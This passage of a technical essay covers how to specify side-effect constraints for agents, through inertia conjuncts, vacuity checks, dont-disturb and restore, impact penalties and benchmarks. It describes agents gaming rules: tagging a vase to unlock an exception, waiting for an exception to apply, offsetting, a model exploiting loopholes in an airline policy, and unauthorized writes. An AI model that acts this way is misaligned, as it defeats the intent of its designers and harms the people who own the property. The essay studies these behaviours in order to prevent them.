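The regress stops at a fluent that the agent cannot influence, either directly or through other fluents and people. The designer can look for one by tracing each condition back through the successor-state axioms until none of the agent's actions appear. In the corridor, for example, γ+ for Waste is a = tag, so the robot controls that condition. But the axioms contain only the influences that someone has modelled, and a model of the corridor is unlikely to include how staff decide what to tag.

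A fact about the past is one place to stop. If TaggedAtStart records whether the vase had a tag when the task began, nothing the robot does during the task can change it:

□(Present ∧ ○¬Present → TaggedAtStart ∧ ○discard)

This excludes even legitimate tags that staff attach later. An agent that plans across several deliveries could also tag the vase during one delivery and discard it during the next.

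An agent can wait for a condition it cannot influence, such as the arrival of evening in the taxi example. Suppose the household lets the robot shove the vase aside at night, and waiting carries the usual penalty of 1 per step. If night falls after w steps, then waiting, shoving and passing earns 8 − w, which is more than the detour earns if w is below 3. Fixing the condition's value at the start also prevents this, because a task that begins by day would never qualify for the exception.

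Removing the exception stops the robot from exploiting it and leaves □¬(Present ∧ ○¬Present), which requires that the vase never disappear. But the robot must then also leave real rubbish in the corridor, and if the detour is closed, it cannot deliver without violating the formula.

Anthropic tested a repair to the airline policy that describes the unwanted outcome instead of one method of reaching it. When the policy said its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. For a formal rule, the designer has to express the outcome in fluents. One version would require any customer who began with a basic-economy booking to keep the original flights, even if the fare changes. The fluent must follow the customer's trip rather than the booking record, because cancelling and rebooking creates a new record.

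Alcaraz leaves the exceptions in place and changes how the agent ranks its options. The agent learns how likely a rule is to stop applying after each action. If another available action would have made that less likely, the agent counts as responsible for triggering the exception. The simplest version first minimizes violations, then minimizes departures from rules that the agent itself switched off, and only then maximizes reward. In the corridor, neither the detour nor the exception route has any violations. But the robot is responsible for the tag, so it takes the detour, even though it gets 2 less reward that way.

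An agent's responsibility for triggering an exception is not enough to show that it is avoiding the rule. In one of Alcaraz's six benchmark cases, a building may buy electricity from the national grid only after using less than its optimal share of a common supply. Using less just to trigger the exception is avoidance, but Alcaraz considers the purchase acceptable if the building used less because it was sharing energy with its neighbours. In another case, a tram waits at a stop until it is late enough to be allowed to exceed the speed limit.

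A policy that only maximized reward was correct in one of the six cases, and the simplest repair was correct in four. A version that also prefers a fully compliant route to a goal, when there is one, was correct in five. The version that was correct in all six also excuses an agent for triggering an exception on the way to another legitimate goal, which requires the designer to mark which states count as goals. Read literally, Alcaraz's formal definition excuses an agent only if two separate excuses both apply, whereas the benchmark accepts either. The cases are small and deterministic, and they test one agent at a time, so they don't rule out two robots tagging vases for each other.

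### What vacuity checking finds

Model checkers already have a test for formulas that hold vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel, 2010) gives the standard example of a system that satisfies "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment" because it never generates any requests. Such a result can mislead people into thinking the system works. *LASA* (2025), which concerns security properties of computer chips, applies the same idea to □(p → ◇q) in a model where p never occurs.

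To find vacuous satisfaction, a program changes part of the formula and checks it again. In the method of *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), it replaces one occurrence of a literal with "false". If the original specification implies the changed one, that literal contributes nothing, whatever system the specification describes. The same replacement can test one particular run. For the vase, replacing the whole exception with "false" leaves □¬(Present ∧ ○¬Present), and the runs compare as follows:

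| Run | Original conjunct | Exception replaced by "false" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk, five times | true | true | vacuous |
| tag, discard, pass | true | false | not vacuous |

A vacuity check looks for parts of a formula that don't affect whether it is satisfied. It therefore gives a warning about the detour, where the vase never disappears and the exception never matters, but not about the run in which the agent throws the vase away, which satisfies the formula only because of the exception.

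The replacement also has to suit the formula. Present occurs twice in the conjunct, once for the current state and once for the next. If the program sets both to "true", or both to "false", the vase can never disappear and the conjunct always holds. The program would then wrongly conclude that Present is irrelevant to the formula, which was written to protect the vase. Gurfinkel describes trace vacuity, an alternative definition for linear-time formulas that avoids this error by letting the replacement take different values in different states. If Present is true in state 0 and false in state 1, the run "tag, discard, pass" violates the conjunct because the vase has no tag in state 0, which shows that Present is relevant.

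Vacuity checking does find exceptions that can never apply. Suppose the robot may tag only a vase that is in the rubbish log, and may log only a vase that already has a tag. A vase that starts untagged and unlogged will stay that way, so the exception for discarding it never applies. Replacing that exception with "false" changes no run, so the check reports the exception.

A designer can also use the check in reverse. If a plan satisfies the original conjunct but violates it when the exception is replaced with "false", the plan depends on the exception. The designer can then find the step that made the exception's condition true and see who took it. In "tag, discard, pass", the robot made the condition true with its first action. The exception in the mopping example has no condition, so the designer can instead move the vase out of the robot's way and run the robot again. If it stops mopping,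 it was mopping to topple the vase.

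## Restoring or penalising changes instead of listing exceptions

A designer can compare the world with a reference state, usually the state when the robot started, instead of listing exceptions to an inertia conjunct. The robot must then preserve that state, return to it, or incur a penalty for each difference.

### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, gave planners two such instructions, dont-disturb and restore. In one of their examples, a user asks a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows the initial state, that the effects of its actions are certain, and that nothing else changes the world.

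A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if C is false in the initial state or remains true after every action. If C contains variables, this applies to each instance separately. For example, suppose C is "the user's file f is read-protected" and one file is already readable. The agent doesn't have to protect that file, but it must not expose any of the others.

The instruction restore(C) concerns only the end of the plan. If C was true at the start, it must be true at the end, unless the goal entails ¬C. An agent that uncompresses a file to search it would then have to compress it again.

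For the vase, both instructions become LTLf formulas that apply at the first state of the run:

- dont-disturb(Present): Present → □Present
- restore(Present): Present → □(Last → Present)

An inertia conjunct without exceptions, □(Present → ●Present), is slightly stronger than dont-disturb. Both protect a vase that is there at the start, but only the inertia conjunct protects one that someone brings into the corridor halfway through the delivery, because the conjunct compares each state with the one before.

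Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. For example, □Present and □¬Present contradict each other, but the dont-disturb constraints Present → □Present and ¬Present → □¬Present don't, because only one of them applies to any given run. Together they keep the fluent at its initial value. But consistency among the constraints doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach its goal.

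Weld and Etzioni write such a pair as dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P) and state that it forbids any change to P. If P ∧ ¬P is read as a single sentence, their definition would impose no constraint, because that sentence is never true at the start. To get the intended meaning, one must treat each half as a separate constraint. Their planner does prevent changes to P, because every effect on P contradicts P ∧ ¬P, and the planner accepts such an effect only if P already had the value it sets at the start.

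### How the planner responds to a threat

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner calculates the condition R under which one of the action's effects would violate a constraint. Unless R is "false", it has four possible responses:

- Disavow: the effect was already true in the initial state, so the planner accepts the action.
- Confront: the effect has a condition, so the planner makes sure that this condition is false when the action occurs.
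- Evade: the planner makes sure that R is false after the action.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another.

Under dont-disturb(Present), the planner has to refuse a shove because the vase was in its place at the start, the shove's effect has no condition, and R, being "true", cannot be made false. The planner could confront a discard by keeping the vase untagged, but the discard would then not clear the way, so only the detour remains.

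Evasion becomes possible when the constraint contains an "or". Weld and Etzioni protect files with the condition "f is on tape or f still exists", so the planner can delete a file after copying it to tape. The corresponding constraint for the vase is dont-disturb(Present ∨ Waste). For a shove, R is now ¬Waste, so the planner can evade the threat by tagging the vase first, which is the loophole from the previous section. Evasion is harmless for the file because the tape preserves its contents, but tagging a vase doesn't preserve it.

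The constraint also mentions no actions, so it allows a robot to shove a tagged vase as well as discard it. The following table compares the formulas in a corridor where the robot can also put the vase back with the action `replace`.

| Run | dont-disturb(Present) | dont-disturb(Present ∨ Waste) | restore(Present) | Inertia conjunct with discard as exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk, five times | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
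| tag, discard, pass | violated | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| tag, shove, pass | violated | satisfied | violated | violated |
| shove, pass, replace | violated | violated | satisfied | violated |

### Ranking the constraints and the goal

Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. Their agent therefore refuses to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it carries out a request even if it has to leave a file uncompressed. A formula joined to the goal by "and" can't rank below it, because a run that violates the formula fails the whole task. To rank restoration lower, a designer can make delivery the first objective and delivery with restoration a second, stricter one, as in the multi-tier planning of De Giacomo and colleagues.

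The formal definition of restore does not fully match this ranking. It allows a lasting change only if the goal logically entails it. When the detour is closed, the robot has to remove the vase to deliver the parcel, but Delivered doesn't entail ¬Present. Under the definition, every possible delivery therefore violates restore. The planner is less strict because it drops any clean-up goal it can't achieve.

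The planner first plans for the main goal without considering tidiness, then adds actions to clean up. If the corridor example has no "replace" action, the first phase may choose "shove, pass". The second phase then can't put the vase back, even though the detour would have left no mess. Weld and Etzioni describe this weakness and note that returning to the first phase could require searching every way of reaching the goal. They had not met the problem in the cases they investigated, because most software commands and kitchen actions are reversible.

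If the vase is in its place at the start, dont-disturb(Present) means that ¬Present must never occur. Later planners have better methods for such conditions. The planner in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) learns during its search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition. This often works better than only discarding states in which the condition already holds.

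### Counting changed fluents

With dont-disturb and restore, the designer still has to name what the robot should protect. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) instead covers every fluent in the model. A fluent side effect is a change in a fluent's value between the initial and final states that the goal does not specify. A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal with as few fluent side effects as possible.

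If only Present and Waste count, the shove has one side effect, tagging and discarding the vase has two, and the detour has none. But the corridor also has six propositions that record the robot's progress along the detour. After five walks, "zero steps" has become false and "five or more steps" has become true. If these changes count too, the detour has two side effects and the planner chooses the shove. The designer has to exclude the progress propositions or weight changes to them less than changes to the vase.

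To find a fluent-preserving plan, Klassen and colleagues turn side effects into action costs. The robot's ordinary actions have cost 0. Once it has reached the goal, it can perform a special action, end, which rules out further ordinary actions. The planner must then perform one bookkeeping action for each fluent that the goal does not mention. This action has cost 0 if the fluent has its initial value and cost 1 otherwise. The total cost is therefore the number of side effects, and an existing planner can minimize it. In the corridor without the step counter, "shove, pass, end" leads to a cost of 1 for Present. Because walking has cost 0, the planner would accept a detour of any length to avoid this.

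### Preserving what other agents can do

A small number of changes can still do a lot of harm, so Klassen and colleagues also measure how a plan affects other agents. A goal side effect makes another agent's goal unachievable. A policy side effect prevents another agent from reaching its goal by following its existing policy, even if it could still reach the goal another way. Every goal side effect also blocks any policy that would have achieved that goal.

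In their Canadian wildlife example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. It can clean up to three cells, which is enough to open routes to the tree and the fountain, leaving only the wood out of reach. But the raccoon can't follow its planned path to the fountain, so two policies are blocked. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, an earlier version of the work by Klassen and McIlraith, shows that cleaning three other cells preserves both of the beaver's policies and blocks only the raccoon's. Saving all three goals would require cleaning four cells.

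The compilations for these measures use the same bookkeeping with different tests. For policies, the planner works backwards through the other agent's plan to find the states from which some final part of that plan would still succeed. For goals, the planner copies the state after the robot has finished, lets another agent act and then resets the state for the next test.

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the wildlife example and on adapted problems about air travel, painting floors and storing crates. Adding up their results over the ten distinct problems gives:

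| Type of plan | Changed fluents | Blocked policies, out of 52 | Blocked goals, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent-preserving | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Policy-preserving | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Goal-preserving | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimizing the number of changed fluents helped other agents only a little. In the wildlife problem, it reduced the changes from 17 to 13, but the truck still blocked all three goals. In one floor-painting problem, the fluent-preserving plan blocked a goal that the standard plan left achievable.

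The better plans took longer to find. Standard planning took at most half a second on these ten problems, while goal-preserving planning took between 14 and 97 seconds, not counting compilation. Irrelevant objects also slowed the method. When Klassen and colleagues added two duplicates of every object in a storage problem, the compilation time for fluent-preserving plans rose from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds and the planning time from 7 to 163.5 seconds.

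To protect the vase in this way, the designer could include the owner's possible goal of putting flowers in it. The designer then has to list goals or policies instead of exceptions. The method also assumes that the other agents act only after the robot has finished.

### Choosing a baseline

All these methods compare the outcome with the initial state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) objects to penalizing distance from that state because the agent would then resist changes from every other source, including people. Classical planning avoids this objection by assuming that nobody else acts. In a shared corridor, the penalty would again give the robot a reason to keep the owner out.

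The usual alternative is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that "nothing" can be hard to define. For example, a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is not behaving passively. The result also depends on how the designer represents the state, because a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

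In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds. At each step the agent receives r − βd, where r is the task reward, d is the deviation from the baseline and β sets the strength of the penalty. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a nearby goal. In another, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off.

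| Baseline | State used for comparison | What the agent does with the sushi | What the agent does with the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the state at the start | takes it off the belt | takes it off the belt |
| Inaction | the state if the agent had never acted | leaves it alone | takes it off, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | the state if the agent had skipped its last action | leaves it alone | takes it off the belt |

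The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. The agent therefore collects the reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back to remove the deviation. This behaviour is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents it by penalising each change only once.

The results in the table use discounted relative reachability as the measure of deviation:

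d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the present state, s′ₜ is the baseline state, S is the set of all states, and the sum runs over every s in S. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from x. The measure is therefore the average loss of reachability. A simpler measure depends only on how easily the agent can return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any action that makes that state unreachable, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no greater than for breaking one.

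The stepwise baseline also has a weakness, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* with an agent that has to open a door to leave a house. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A forecast of delayed effects penalizes the agent for opening the door, which it has to do anyway. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of what would happen by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore recommend running the inaction baseline from the start of the task. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes that this baseline needs a full simulation and may encourage offsetting, and concludes that every baseline has some disadvantage.

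An inertia conjunct doesn't require predicting what would have happened without the robot, but the designer has to list other people's changes as exceptions. The conjunct gives the robot no reason to undo a rescue, but also no reason to repair damage.

### Recent work with software agents

In late 2026 the comparison with inaction was still standard in this literature, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). But researchers now test for side effects in databases and file systems, where a program can record each change exactly.

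*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a benchmark of 224 tasks in copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. It compares the database before and after each run. The agent fails the task if the task description doesn't explain every difference, except in fields such as timestamps that the designer chose to ignore. This is explanation closure applied to the net change, with the task's expected results in place of actions. Each agent works in its own copy, so nobody else's changes interfere with the comparison. A change that the agent completely reverses is allowed, as it would be under restore.

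*Task Success Is Not Enough* uses a stricter test that checks every successful write against those the user authorized, so an unauthorized write counts even if the agent later undoes it. Across 11 models and 201 office tasks, 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal included an unauthorized write. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before writing anything. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1%. Over all runs, the rate by model ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

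*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for the same combination in coding agents that finish a harmless task but cause damage along the way. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much fuel an agent will give up to avoid killing animals when the task never mentions that harm. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that most work on side effects in language-model agents concerns evaluation. Two recent experiments tested whether penalties can prevent side effects.

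Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small language model on shell tasks with a reward for success and a penalty for each destructive command. The model averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on success alone. Success rates were about 10% and 12%, a difference within the variation between training runs. In a separate test with a penalty but no reward for success, task success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. Li and Shi therefore keep the outcome reward as the main incentive and penalise specific bad actions, never a lack of progress. Their rules must still identify those actions in advance.

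In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another that harmed an absent team. A penalty reduced harm among the favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of the errors a favour had caused seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant it.

### Comparing the options for the vase

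The table below compares four specifications, using the earlier rewards of 10 for a delivery and minus 1 per step. The inertia conjuncts allow the robot to discard a tagged vase but allow only staff to attach the tag. Restoration ranks below delivery but above saving steps, and the robot plans for delivery and restoration together. The penalty is 4 for each of Present and Waste whose final value differs from its initial value. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the detour takes five steps, the vase starts untagged and the robot can't put it back.

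| Situation | Inertia conjuncts | dont-disturb(Present) | restore(Present) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | detour | detour | detour | detour |
| The detour takes eight steps | detour | detour | detour | shove |
| The detour is closed | no delivery | no delivery | shove | shove |
| The robot can put the vase back | detour | detour | shove, pass, replace | shove, pass, replace |
| Staff tagged the vase beforehand | discard | detour | detour | detour |

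Only the inertia conjuncts let the robot clear away real rubbish while still stopping it from shoving an untagged vase when the detour is long or closed. They are the best choice when the household accepts only a few kinds of change and can name them.

Restoration suits changes the robot can reverse, such as opening a drawer or moving a chair, but it also allows temporary changes that may be dangerous. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of someone who leaves the front door open while shopping and closes it on returning. They suggest adding up the differences from the initial state after every action. If the penalty of 4 applied after each action that left the vase out of its place, "shove, pass, replace" would earn 7 − 8 = −1, so the robot would take the detour.

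A penalty is useful when the designer can't list the exceptions, as in a building where many fluents change for good reasons. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) argue that a strict rule against irreversible change would prevent an agent from making an omelette, however much people wanted one. A penalty can let the agent break the eggs but still make it walk around a vase. It can also close the loophole in the exception, because the tag counts as a change. With a penalty of β per changed fluent, tagging and discarding the vase earns 7 − 2β, which is always less than the 8 − β for shoving it.

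The designer must still choose β. For the five-step detour, β must again be above 3, but it must also stay below 8 if the robot should deliver the parcel when the detour is closed. For an eight-step detour, β must be above 6. A household that would not give up the vase for any delivery should protect it with a hard constraint, and can still use restoration for the doors and a penalty for the remaining fluents.
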